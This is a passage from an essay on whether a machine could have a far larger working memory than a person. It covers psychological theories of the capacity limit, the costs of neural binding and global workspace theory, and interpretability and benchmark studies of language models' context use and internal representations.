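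Halford and colleagues conclude from this that people who can't represent the structure of a task can't devise a method for it themselves and need someone to teach them one. Children learn long multiplication from a teacher, and very few would invent it. This is a difficulty for the view that working in steps can replace a larger working memory, because people may be able to follow each step without being able to hold enough in mind to devise the steps. Still, somebody did invent long multiplication, and people can also find methods by trial and error or by improving existing ones, which a civilisation has a long time to do.

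A person who can't use either method will often simplify the problem by leaving out some of the relations. This is dangerous because it works most of the time. For example, someone who checks three medicines two at a time will approve a mixture that is harmful only when a patient takes all three, because each pair passes the check.

### Can every relation be broken into small ones?

If some relations between many variables could be understood only by holding the whole relation in mind at once, people would be unable to think about them, and the argument that a larger working memory would allow new kinds of thought would be much stronger. Halford and colleagues offer a way to test whether a particular relation can be split into parts.

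Suppose John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. These facts involve three variables (a person, a game and a place), but two simpler lists contain the same information. One shows who played what (John tennis, John soccer, Mark soccer), and the other shows where people played each game (tennis at the school, soccer at the park). Combining the lists gives exactly the original three facts, so nobody needs to relate more than two variables at a time.

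If Mark also played soccer at the school, the second list would have to include soccer at the school, and combining the lists would produce the false fact that John played soccer there too. Splitting the facts by person or by place fails in a similar way. By this test, the four facts form a relation among three variables that can't be reduced to relations between two.

Naming each occasion can reduce a relation among three things to relations between pairs. If E1 is the time John played tennis at the school, then E1 involved John, E1 involved tennis, and E1 involved the school. Each statement relates only two things, and nothing is lost. Halford and colleagues reply that somebody has to consider John, tennis and the school together to create E1. Naming therefore saves effort later, but the first person to think about the facts still has to relate three variables.

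The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce worked on the same question from the late 1860s until his death. He held that some relations between three things can't be reduced to relations between two, but that every relation between four or more things can be reduced to relations between three. The thesis is contentious, but counting the places in a relation, one for each thing it relates, shows why he might have thought so. Joining two relations at a shared thing uses up one place in each. For example, joining "Anna is a parent of Ben" and "Ben is a parent of Carla" at Ben gives "Anna is a grandparent of Carla", which has 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 places. Joining more two-place relations in this way never gives more than two places. But joining two three-place relations gives 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 places, and adding a third gives five. "Anna sold Ben the book for £10", which relates four things, can therefore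 be broken down into "Anna was the seller and Ben the buyer in this deal" and "this deal exchanged the book for £10", each of which relates three things, counting the deal.

In 1954, the American philosopher W. V. Quine proved a result that seems to contradict Peirce. He showed how to translate any theory written in standard logic, however many places its relations have, into a theory whose only relation has two places. He used sets to record order. The set {x, y} contains x and y in no particular order, but {{x}, {x, y}} also records which comes first, because x appears in both parts. Quine used such sets as ordered pairs, and made longer sequences by pairing x with the pair of y and z, and so on. A fact about Anna, Ben and the book can then become a fact about a single object, the sequence of all three.

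Peirce and Quine reach different answers because they use different rules. Quine adds a new object for each sequence he needs and lets the same object appear in any number of statements. When Peirce joins relations, each shared place connects exactly two of them. If three statements share the occasion E1, Peirce counts that sharing as a relation between three things. Making the set {x, y} out of x and y is also a three-place relation, between x, y and the set. Quine's theorem is correct, but the objects he added bring back a three-place relation.

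For a mind with a small working memory, Peirce's count is the more useful one, since it includes the work of combining items. If he is right, a mind that could relate only two things at a time would be seriously limited, but one that can relate three can handle any relation, provided it can name intermediate results and store them somewhere. People can relate about four, so they are already past the last threshold in Peirce's thesis. Under that thesis, going from four to four thousand would not add to the relations a mind can express, as going from two to three does. But being able to express a relation in this way doesn't guarantee that people will find the right intermediate results, or that there will be few enough of them to be practical.

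### Five switches

Five switches on a wall control a lamp, which lights up when an odd number of them are on. Someone who sees only four of the switches knows nothing about whether the lamp is lit until they see the fifth. This is true whichever four they see and however those are set. If three of the four are on, for instance, the lamp is lit when the fifth is off and unlit when it is on.

When a lamp's state depends on whether an odd or even number of five switches are on, a child could work it out by going along the row and remembering a single word, "odd" or "even". The word starts as "even", changes at each switch that is on, and otherwise stays the same. A mind therefore doesn't have to hold the whole relation at once, even though it connects six variables, the five switches and the lamp, and a person who considers fewer of them learns nothing about it.

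| Switch | Position | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | odd |
| 2 | off | odd |
| 3 | on | even |
| 4 | on | odd |
| 5 | off | odd |

After five steps the person knows that the lamp is lit. Each step relates three variables (the old word, the switch and the new word), which is all that Peirce's thesis requires. The method would work just as well for a million switches. So the fact that no part of a problem gives away any of the answer doesn't show that anyone has to consider the whole problem at once. Anyone who wants to defend the fourth premise needs a better example than this. (The switches are an unusually easy case, because one word sums up everything that matters about the switches so far, and other problems need a longer summary or many more steps.)

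The child also had the advantage of knowing the rule. Suppose someone doesn't know it and has only a written record of the 32 possible settings and whether the lamp was lit in each. They look for a pattern as people usually do, by comparing the lamp with one switch, then with two together, and so on. They find nothing with up to four switches, because for every setting of any four, the lamp was lit with the fifth switch in one position and unlit with it in the other. They might reasonably conclude that the switches aren't connected to the lamp. Bostrom's cards were a smaller version of the same problem. Under the rule "red and round, or blue and square", knowing only a card's colour or only its shape doesn't help to predict whether it fits.

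A mind that could relate all six variables at once might see the rule directly in the record, but it might not, because holding the variables is different from noticing what they have in common. A person who could touch the switches would soon find the rule by flipping them one at a time, since every flip changes the lamp. But a person who has only the record must get the idea of odd and even from somewhere else before remembering one word is enough.

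## Why the human limit exists and what a larger capacity would cost

The third premise requires a machine that holds far more items than a person. How hard it would be to build depends partly on why the human limit exists, and psychologists have offered several explanations. If human memories just fade too quickly, an engineer can build memories that don't, but the problem is much harder if every extra item makes the others harder to use.

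### Fading, sharing and interference

In *What Limits Working Memory Capacity?* (2016), Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues compared three explanations: decay, a shared resource and interference.

According to the decay explanation, items fade unless a person refreshes them by repeating them or turning attention to them one at a time, so people can hold only as many items as they can refresh before the first is lost. People remember about as many words as they can say in two seconds, which seems to fit this explanation. But once experimenters control for the words' complexity, the time it takes to say them makes no difference.

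Decay is a worse explanation of the limit for pictures. By one estimate, attention takes 50 milliseconds to refresh an item. If people can hold only four pictures because the first fades before they can refresh a fifth, a picture must fade in about 200 milliseconds. Even a simple choice between two buttons occupies attention for longer than that, so it would wipe out everything in visual memory, which is very unlikely. People also show the usual limit of two or three objects even when there is no delay before the test.

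According to a related theory, a full memory always takes the same time to search. To measure search speed, experimenters show people a short list and then ask whether a particular item was on it. Each extra item on the list adds a few hundredths of a second to the time people take to answer. In a comparison of earlier studies, Cavanagh found that people took 33 milliseconds per digit and could remember 7.7 digits, while for nonsense syllables they took 73 milliseconds each and could remember 3.4. Multiplying the time per item by the number of items remembered gives about a quarter of a second in both cases.

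Lisman and Idiart proposed a brain mechanism that would limit how many items working memory can hold. In their model, a fast brain wave of 40 cycles a second runs inside a slower one of 5 to 12. Each item gets one fast cycle, and the brain goes through the whole set once in every slow cycle. Eight fast cycles fit into a slow cycle when the slow wave runs at 5 cycles a second, and three fit when it runs at 12. If this were the whole explanation, a machine with a fast wave a thousand times quicker and a slow wave still at 5 cycles a second could hold 8,000 items.

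Later measurements fit the theory less well. People search digits, letters and words at nearly the same speed (36, 38 and 36 milliseconds per item), but they remember 7.7 digits and only 5.5 words. Uittenhove and Vergauwe (2019), in *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, tested the same people on three verbal and three visual materials and found no evidence of a single law covering both kinds. But they couldn't rule one out, because many people appeared to search long lists faster than short ones, which makes the measurements hard to trust.

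The limit may still come from a shared resource, but that explanation doesn't easily account for mixed lists. People remember some letters followed by some digits better than an equally long list of letters, and two colours plus two orientations better than four colours. If every item took a share of one supply, mixing the kinds shouldn't help. A defender could propose a separate supply for each kind of item, but remembering digits still interferes somewhat with remembering locations, so there would have to be a common supply as well.

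The remaining explanation is that items interfere with each other. Oberauer and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. People may confuse items whose cues are too similar. Items may be superimposed, like several words printed on top of one another. Or a new item may take over features that it shares with an old one, leaving the old one without them. There is direct evidence that items mix. When people remembered two striped patterns and then reproduced one, they made its stripes too much like the other's.

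Interference also explains the mixed-list results, because a letter is easier to confuse with another letter than with a digit. Oberauer and colleagues concluded that interference fits the evidence best, although it has difficulties too, and that decay is untenable as an explanation of the limit for words. In the University of Zurich's *The Capacity Limit of Working Memory*, his group says the limit is "probably not" due to decay, "maybe" due to a limited resource, and "probably to a large degree" due to interference.

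In *Modeling working memory* (2012), Oberauer, Lewandowsky and colleagues built a neural network that works this way. It represents each item and each list position as a pattern of activity, and the patterns for different positions partly overlap. The network stores the links between items and positions in a single set of connections, one on top of another. In this model, people also store anything they have to process between items, even if they don't want to remember it, and they need free time to clear it out. A network like this should often return a word that was on the list but in a different position, which is the mistake students made most often in Oberauer's experiments with word lists.

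The three explanations imply different requirements for a machine with a larger working memory. If decay is the cause, the machine needs memories that last longer or a quicker way to refresh them, and both are easy to provide. If items share a resource, it needs more of the resource, perhaps a hundred times as much for a hundred times as many items. If items interfere, more storage helps only if it also keeps them apart. Computers already do this by giving every value its own address. But an address doesn't encode what the value means or how it relates to other values, which may be why brains let their memories overlap.

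### The cost of keeping things in order

The physicist Mikhail Rabinovich and his colleague Christian Bick found a different obstacle in a mathematical model of how the brain recalls a list. Each item has its own cluster of neurons. The active cluster suppresses the others until the next one on the list takes over. The sequence is stable if small disturbances die away before they activate the wrong cluster. A longer list has more clusters to suppress, so the suppression has to be stronger.

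Rabinovich, Tristan and Varona (2013), in *Neural Dynamics of Attentional Cross-Modality Control*, say that the inhibition required rises exponentially with the number of items if excitation stays the same. According to Schenkman (2009), in *In the Brain, Seven Is A Magic Number*, recalling seven items takes about 15 times as much inhibition as recalling three, and recalling ten about 50 times as much. These figures don't fit a steady exponential rate, since inhibition nearly doubles with each item from three to seven but grows by only about half with each item from seven to ten. There is a limit to how strongly neurons can inhibit each other, and Rabinovich and Bick found that under reasonable assumptions this limits capacity to about seven items. The review *Heteroclinic networks for brain dynamics* more cautiously describes this as a possible origin of the limit, since the model gives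 only the order of magnitude.

Predicting roughly the right capacity is weak evidence for a model in any case, because models with different mechanisms do it too. *Segmentation algorithms and modeling of recurrent bursting events* (2024) describes a model in which several groups of neurons fire in turn. Its capacity is the time before the same group fires again, divided by the gap between one group's burst and the next, which comes to about four. Hearing Review's *Computer simulations explain limitations of working memory* describes a simulation of the parietal lobe in which active cells inhibit their neighbours more strongly as the number of pictures grows, until no more can be held. The limit is between two and seven pictures, and stimulation from the frontal lobes can partly offset it.

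A network can also get around the limit by using chunks. *Learning of Chunking Sequences in Cognition and Behavior* presents a model of the same general kind as Rabinovich's, but it steps through a sequence of groups and a sequence of items within each group. With seven groups of seven items, it would go through 49 items without keeping more than seven in order at any level. S.F. grouped his digits in much the same way, and both methods have the drawback that items in different groups are never active together.

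Even if Rabinovich and Bick are right about the brain, their result applies to only one way of storing a list. A computer numbers the entries and reads them in order, so it doesn't have to suppress anything, even with a million entries. The result is a problem for someone who wants to build a machine by enlarging a brain, but it isn't a general argument against large working memories.

### Relating everything to everything

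A more general difficulty is that the number of possible relations grows much faster than the number of items. Among n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. There are 2ⁿ possible groups of any size, because each item can be in a group or out of it. Subtracting the empty group and the n groups with only one member leaves 2ⁿ − n − 1.

| Items | Pairs | Groups of three | All groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
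| 4 | 6 | 4 | 11 |
| 7 | 21 | 35 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | about 10³⁰¹ |

No machine could consider every group that can be formed from a thousand items. Erasing one bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy, and at room temperature the Sun's entire output could power about 10⁴⁷ erasures a second. If considering a group required only one erasure, a computer using all that power could consider every group from at most about 156 items in a second.

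But a mind doesn't have to consider every group to make good use of a thousand items. A person with four items in mind probably doesn't consider all 11 groups either. If Peirce was right that relations among three things are enough to build all the others, a machine could accomplish a lot by checking only pairs and groups of three. At a billion groups a second, it would check every pair in half a millisecond and every group of three in a sixth of a second.

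The search becomes hard when pairs and threes of switches give no clue. Suppose there are a thousand switches on the wall, and the lamp depends on whether an odd number of a particular ten are on. The machine has a record of many random settings and has to work out which ten matter. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten, so trying them all at a billion a second would take about eight million years. Holding all thousand switches in mind at once wouldn't reduce the number of groups to try.

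A better method exists if the machine suspects that the rule is about odd and even numbers. It can treat each setting in the record as an equation and solve the equations together. With a thousand switches, this takes under a billion simple operations, provided the record has no mistakes. A large memory helps by holding the equations, but most of the reduction in work comes from the method. The table therefore gives good reason to doubt that a machine with a thousand items in mind would automatically see all the relations among them, but little reason to doubt that it could hold the items or find many of the relations.

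### What it costs to bind items together

Working memory also has to hold bindings between things, and in some neural networks these take a lot of storage. In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed tensor-product binding, in which the network represents each thing as a vector, or list of numbers. To bind two things, it multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other.

For example, let the role "lover" be (1, 0) and the role "loved" be (0, 1), and let John be (3, 1) and Mary (2, 5). Binding John to "lover" gives the grid with 3 and 1 in the top row and zeros in the bottom row. Binding Mary to "loved" gives zeros in the top row and 2 and 5 in the bottom. The network adds the grids together:

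| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Lover | 3 | 1 |
| Loved | 2 | 5 |

To retrieve the person who loves, the network multiplies the top row by 1 and the bottom row by 0, then adds the results to get (3, 1), which represents John. To retrieve the person who is loved, it multiplies the top row by 0 and the bottom row by 1, which gives Mary. No information is lost, and John can't be mistaken for the person who is loved.

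In *Relational processing in higher cognition*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips used a version that binds all the parts of a fact at once. "John loves Mary" needs one vector for "loves" and one for each person, and the network multiplies all three together. Given any two, it can recover the third. A relation among n things needs n + 1 vectors. If each vector has d numbers, the network needs dⁿ⁺¹ units, one for every product.

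With 100 numbers in each vector, a relation among four things takes 100⁵ (10¹⁰) units. The human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so this would just about fit. A relation among five things takes 10¹² units, more than ten times the number of neurons. A relation among ten takes 10²², over a hundred billion times the number of neurons. Halford and colleagues think this exponential growth naturally explains why people's capacity is limited. If a machine had to bind things the same way, even an enormous one could relate only a few more variables than a person.

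The calculation shows why there could be a limit, but not why it should be four, because d, the number of numbers in each vector, can be chosen to make the formula give the human limit. If d is 10, 10¹⁰ units are enough for a relation among nine things. If d is 1,000, a relation among four things needs 10¹⁵ units.

A network doesn't have to keep all the products. In the 1990s Tony Plate developed a way to compress them. If two vectors have 100 numbers each, there are 10,000 products, and his method adds these up in sets of 100 to make a new vector of 100 numbers. The network can bind this vector to a third, and then to a fourth, and the result still has 100 numbers. But since each number is a sum of many products, the network can recover the original vectors only approximately.

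In *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018) worked out how much such networks can store. Suppose a network has 10,000 units and a vocabulary of a thousand words, each represented by 10,000 numbers randomly set to +1 or −1. To store a list, the network shuffles its current contents in the same fixed way before adding each word. The number of times a word has been shuffled records how long ago it was added. To recall a word, the network undoes the shuffles made since that word was added, then compares the result with every word in its vocabulary by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the products.

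The right word scores about 10,000 because all its numbers match. Each other word on the list adds 10,000 random pluses and minuses, which mostly cancel and typically leave noise of about 100. The noise from different words also partly cancels, so a hundred words typically add about 1,000, and the right word still stands out easily. With a thousand words on the list, the noise is typically about 3,200. A few of the thousand words in the network's vocabulary will then score about 10,000 by chance, and the network picks the right one only about half the time.

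If the network has 100,000 units instead, the right word scores 100,000 and the noise from a thousand words is about 10,000. The network is as reliable with a thousand words as the smaller one was with a hundred. Ten times as many units hold ten times as many items, which is far better than the exponential growth in units that tensor products require. Frady and colleagues also found that a more elaborate readout method can reduce the noise if the network is large enough for what it stores, but it takes much more computation.

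However, a network that compresses an endless stream of items has to let old ones fade to make room for new ones. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) describes a trade-off in which the longer the network keeps its items, the less clearly it can recover each one. Because the network stores its items on top of one another, each new item also makes all the others slightly noisier. Oberauer and colleagues think similar interference limits human working memory.

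Such a network retrieves each of its thousand words by looking up what was in one particular place, much as a person looks up a line in a notebook, so comparing two words takes two lookups. A machine with many copies of the readout could look up every place at once, but each copy would need extra hardware, and comparing the results would need more. The resources needed for a larger capacity therefore depend a lot on what the machine has to do with its items. Holding a thousand bound items looks feasible. Comparing all the pairs takes more resources, though still not an impossible amount, and considering every group is impossible.

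### Whether a small memory has advantages

Some researchers think a small working memory is useful in itself. If they are right, a machine with a larger one might learn more slowly or less well.

The psychologist Yaakov Kareev argued that a small working memory should help people notice real connections sooner, because small samples tend to exaggerate correlations. Someone who can keep only about seven examples in mind will judge from those seven whether, say, tall plants have larger flowers. If the true correlation is 0.5, slightly more than half of all samples of seven will show a stronger one.

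A person who judges from seven examples will also notice connections that don't exist. When two things are completely unrelated, about a quarter of all samples of seven still show a correlation stronger than 0.5, positive or negative. With samples of a hundred, this almost never happens. Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson made this objection to Kareev in 2005, and it seems decisive if false alarms are harmful. A mind with a large memory could still look at only seven examples whenever a quick guess was good enough.

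In *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993), Jeffrey Elman tried to teach a network grammar by having it read sentences one word at a time and predict the next word. Some sentences had clauses inside them, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls", where "see" has to agree with "boys", not "dogs". The network failed when he trained it on all the sentences from the start. It succeeded when he wiped its memory after every three or four words at first, then gradually let it remember more. With a short memory, the network could learn only the simplest patterns, and these helped it make sense of the longer sentences later.

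Douglas Rohde and David Plaut tried similar training in 1999 and found no advantage in starting small. Their networks learned at least as well from full sentences, especially when the sentences were more like real ones, in which a verb such as "chase" takes some subjects and objects more often than others. Even Elman's result would not favour a permanently small memory, because his network needed its full memory in the end. At most, he showed that a machine with a large memory might need to start training with a smaller one.

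The difficulty of learning also seems to explain why merging similar items worked better than extra storage in Soni and Frank's simulations. A network has to learn which store to put each item in and which one to read later, and it learns only from being rewarded for right answers. There are 24 ways to put four items into four separate stores, but 1,680 ways to put them into eight, so a network with eight stores gets less practice with each. A network that merges items keeps using the same few stores, so it learns to use them more quickly. Soni and Frank suggest that this difficulty could be why human capacity is limited.

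This drawback comes from having to learn to use the stores, and it depends on how the network learns. A programmer could specify where a machine puts things. A machine that did have to learn by reward could learn once, however slowly, and then be copied. People can't copy what they have learned into one another, so a limit that makes sense for them might not make sense for a machine.

Steven Frankland, Taylor Webb and Jonathan Cohen offer a more fundamental reason in *No Coincidence, George* (2021). A mind can apply what it has learned about red apples to a red berry only if it uses the same code for red in both. But when it sees a red square and a blue circle, its codes for red, blue, square and circle are active at once, and it can easily lose track of which colour goes with which shape. A separate code for every combination would avoid the confusion, but ten colours and ten shapes would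 then need 100 codes instead of 20, and the mind would have to learn about red squares and red circles separately. On this view, people can hold only a few things in mind at a time because they reuse the same codes for many things, which also makes them good at dealing with new ones.

Of these arguments, this one is the hardest to reconcile with the third premise. It explains why the overlap that causes interference might be worth having, and it suggests that a machine can't simply separate its items and keep all the other advantages of human thought. But it doesn't follow that a machine must be limited to four items. Plate's compressed codes reuse the same vector for red wherever it occurs, and bind it to a square or a circle when necessary. These codes are noisy, but a larger network reduces the noise. If machines can use codes like these, each extra item requires a larger network, and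 an engineer can decide how large to make it.

### Whether a vast workspace would still be a workspace

Global workspace theory gives a different reason to doubt the third premise. The theory, which began with the psychologist Bernard Baars, holds that the brain has many specialised processes that mostly work separately, such as those for recognising faces and parsing sentences. The workspace is the small part of the brain's information that is available to all of them at once for report and reasoning. Someone who becomes conscious of a smell of smoke can say so, remember where they left the matches and walk to the kitchen, because all the processes involved have access to that information.

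Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe limited capacity as one of the marks of a conscious workspace. They say the human workspace can attend to only one representation at a time, which is why people concentrating on one thing can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit. That limit is tighter than the three or four items usually attributed to working memory. If they are right, a larger working memory might just give the workspace more to choose from, and a mind with a thousand items ready could still think about only one at a time.

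Some theorists go further and make the limit part of the definition of a workspace. Tait, Rode and Bensemann (2026), in *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems*, list six conditions it must meet. One is that a process selects what gets in and keeps the rest from having the same influence. Another is that the workspace can hold only a certain number of items, k, at once, and that when there are too many candidates, the system chooses among them by some priority, such as relevance to its goals. By this definition, a system that broadcast all its information would not have a workspace.

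But the definition sets no upper limit on k. A machine that selects a thousand items out of a billion selects more strictly than one that selects four out of a hundred. A workspace of a thousand items seems to qualify, as long as items compete to enter it.

A better argument for a small workspace is that the processes have to use what it contains. If a thousand processes each read four items, they do 4,000 readings, but with a thousand items they do a million, and most of what each process reads will have nothing to do with its work. The processes could save effort by reading only the items relevant to them. But then they might pick different items, and the system could lose the main advantage of a workspace, which is that all its parts are dealing with the same thing. For example, a driver who sees a child in the road needs to brake and steer in response to the same child.

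This is a reason to keep the contents consistent, but not to limit their number. The driver's situation also includes the wet road, the lorry behind and the parked car on the left, and a better driver would take all of them into account at once. Dehaene and Naccache discuss a language model that seems to have about 25 concepts active together. They suggest that many of these may be aspects of one object or scene, so that the model has one state of mind with many parts instead of dozens of separate thoughts. A machine with a vast workspace would still have to exclude most of what it knew, and it might still have only one thought at a time, but that thought could have a thousand parts, each available to every process that needed it.

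## What present AI systems hold at once

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can draw on the text of several books to answer one question, so a machine that holds far more than a person may already exist. But the third premise is about relating many items in a single step as well as storing them. Whether present models satisfy it depends on which part of them we compare with human working memory.

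### Where a model could hold information

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It writes by choosing one token, adding it to the text, and using the longer text to choose the next. Its context window is the text it can use when choosing each token. This includes the user's question, any accompanying documents, and whatever the model has already written.

For each token in the window, the model also keeps a vector of thousands of numbers. At first the vector represents little more than the token itself. The model then adds to it in a fixed series of steps called layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes this vector as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary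 and uses the scores to choose the next token.

A mechanism called attention moves information between tokens. The model scores each earlier token against the current one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the information in the earlier tokens' vectors. In "Anna rang Ben because she was late", the model might give "Anna" most of the weight when it processes "she".

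Attention lets a model do more with its context window than store text. A person who wants to compare a new sentence with everything in a book has to reread the book. A standard model scores every token against every earlier one, about 500 billion pairs in a text of a million tokens, and each layer does this several times. Present systems therefore already do the all-pairs comparison that looked like an obstacle to a large working memory. However, each comparison produces only a single number, and attention averages what it retrieves into one vector of fixed length, so a model can compare a huge number of tokens and still combine very little in one place.

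A model can also hold information in reasoning it writes out before answering. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the number of layers is fixed, so a model that needs more steps than it has layers must write intermediate results into its context and read them back. This channel is narrow because a choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, while the vector behind it has thousands of numbers. When the model processes later tokens, it can use the earlier vectors as well as the words, but a result that appears only in the last layer can be passed on only through the token the model writes.

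A model's written reasoning is external memory, and its context window is something like a book that it can search all at once. The running vector is the closest match to working memory. But these parts work together, so an experiment that lets a model write notes or look back at a list tests a different ability from one that doesn't.

### How much of a million tokens a model can use

In late 2026 the leading models have context windows of about a million tokens, or about 750,000 English words, which is longer than *War and Peace*. OpenAI's most capable model has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input, according to its specification, *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a million tokens each for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and Anthropic gives the same figure for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. A million tokens is also standard for Google's Gemini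 models, according to Google Cloud's *Long context*.

Models tend to perform worse as their context window fills up, which researchers call "context rot" (The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one-million-token context window to Anthropic's flagship model*). The size of the drop depends on the task. In the easiest tests, the experimenter hides one odd fact in a long text and asks the model for it. Google Cloud claims that Gemini retrieves information more than 99% of the time.

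In a harder test called MRCR, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as for a poem on the same subject, and the model has to reproduce a particular one of the poems, such as the third. Gemini 3 Pro scored 77% with 128,000 tokens and 26.3% with a million, according to Google's own figures, reported by R&D World. To succeed, a model has to link each poem to its place in the conversation. The students in Oberauer's experiment had similar trouble linking only eight words to their places.

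Some models do much better. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* (March 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on MRCR with a million tokens, while the older Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%. Anthropic ran the test itself, and R&D World warns that MRCR has changed over time, which makes scores hard to compare. *Context window lie* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor CodingFleet, gives GPT-5.5 74% and Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6, only 32.2%. But it also gives Gemini 3 Deep Think the 26.3% that Google reported for Gemini 3 Pro, so its table needs checking. All of these models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

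Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 4.6 scored 68.4% on GraphWalks, again with a million tokens. In this test the text lists connections between points in a network, and the model has to find the points a certain number of steps from a starting point. The test is closer to what the third premise requires, because the answer depends on combining facts from different parts of the text. No person could do it from memory, or find the third of several similar poems in 750,000 words after one reading. But these scores don't measure how many facts the model combined at once, since it could have followed the connections one at a time.

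### Reading a model's unspoken words

Gurnee and colleagues looked for something more like working memory inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in 2025. They searched its running vectors for information that the model was ready to put into words, because psychologists treat a person's ability to report something as the main sign that the person is conscious of it. (They take no position on whether the model has experiences.)

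Gurnee and colleagues computed how a tiny change to a vector at one layer would affect the score of each token in the vocabulary, both at that point in the text and later on. In any one text, a change might favour "lemon" for reasons peculiar to that text, so they averaged the effects over a thousand texts. This gave them a direction for each token at each layer. Pushing the vector in the "lemon" direction makes the model more likely, in texts generally, to produce "lemon" at that point or later. They call the set of vectors that can be built by adding up a small number of these directions the J-space. The J stands for Jacobian, the mathematical name for a table of such effects.

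The directions can reveal calculations that don't appear in the model's output. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2 in its head. Claude copied the sentence without mentioning any numbers, but partway through the word "crookedly", the strongest directions were "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers, then "nine" and then "seven" in later ones.

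The J-space also affects what the model says. When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport, the soccer direction was strong and Claude was about to answer "Soccer". After they swapped that direction for the rugby one, it answered "Rugby". In another test, they split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6% or 7% of the representation's variance, but swapping it put the new answer among the model's top five choices in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside part.

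Removing the strongest J-space directions had little effect on tasks such as judging whether a text was positive or finding an answer in a passage, but it ruined the model's performance on questions that take an unspoken intermediate step. For example, to answer how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model first has to get to "spider". On mathematics problems, the removal hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. One would expect working memory to behave this way, so the J-space is a reasonable place to look for a limit.

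### Twenty-five words or one idea

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how much the J-space holds by rebuilding each vector from its J-space directions, adding them one at a time until another helped no more than a random direction would. They typically needed about 25 directions, which never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random ones did. Most of the vector is used for other things, including grammar and routine processing.

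Twenty-five active directions may represent fewer than 25 ideas. After the model read the single word "shark", for example, the active directions included "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". To count items more directly, the researchers also gave the model lists of 80 words and checked, at each comma, which of those words ranked among the 25 strongest directions at any of the middle layers, where the J-space seems to operate.

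When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present at a time, however long the list became, and only one or two were present at any single layer. Most of the six were recent words. When the list had 80 words from one category, such as animals, nearly all of them were present after the model had read the first few, including animals it had not reached yet. When the list changed from animals to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals.

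Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represented the category rather than the individual entries. The category resembles a chunk but preserves less. Someone who remembers "FBI" can recover the letters F, B and I, whereas "animals" doesn't identify the animals on the list. The model would have to use attention to retrieve that information from the earlier words.

Dehaene and Naccache suspected from the start that 25 overstated the number of separate ideas, because the method counts output tokens. After the list experiments, they estimated the capacity at one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total.

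The total of six may still be too high. Layers work one after another, so a word present at an early layer and gone by a later one may not have been available at the same time as the words that replaced it. On this evidence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no more unrelated things in its J-space at once than a person can hold in working memory, and perhaps fewer.

That comparison is unreliable, partly because the method has directions only for single tokens. It can miss a concept that has no one-token name, or break it into pieces. For example, "prompt injection", a trick for slipping hidden instructions to a model, shows up as "prompt" and "injection".

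A more serious problem is that the method detects items but not the bindings between them. Gurnee and colleagues note that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them. The vector might contain the fact that spiders have eight legs, or only three separate words. If the human limit is partly on bindings, as Oberauer argues, counting words isn't enough to compare the model with people. A model with six words in its J-space might relate all of them in one step, or it might have to relate them two at a time.

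The list experiment may also underestimate what the model could hold. People in a memory experiment have to remember the words because the experimenter takes them away, but Claude could look back at the list at any time, so it had little need to keep the words in its J-space. Six may be the number it keeps there by default, and the maximum is still unknown.

A better test of capacity would give the model two things to do at once. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model could think about two concepts together when asked, even at the same token, but had trouble with multi-step sums while also thinking about an unrelated concept. Dehaene and Naccache describe the drop in performance as moderate and take it as a sign of limited capacity, though they think it is unclear whether the limit resembles the human one.

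### Finding the right letter and misreading it

In principle, attention lets a model fetch any earlier item, but the N-back task, a classic test of human working memory, shows that this doesn't always work. People see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. In a 2-back task, the last letter of K, T, R, T is a match because the letter two places earlier is also T. The last letter of T, K, R, T is not a match because the earlier T is three places back. A letter like this, which repeats one from nearly the right place, is called a lure, and people often mistake lures for matches.

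In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) gave the task to 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All the earlier letters stayed in the context window. Gong measured performance by sensitivity, or d′, which is zero for someone who can't tell matches from non-matches. Saying "match" for 90% of matches and 10% of non-matches gives a d′ of about 2.6, while 60% and 40% give about 0.5.

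The median d′ across the models was 2.57 at N = 1, 0.91 at N = 4, and 0.52 at N = 6. The largest model's d′ fell from 4.28 at N = 1 to 1.15 at N = 6. Like people, the models had particular trouble with lures. At N = 2, they wrongly accepted a median of 79% of lures one place away from the right position, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

When the models missed a true match, their most important attention mechanisms had usually focused on the right letter, so most of these errors arose later. The mechanisms failed to do so in only 16% of misses at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4.

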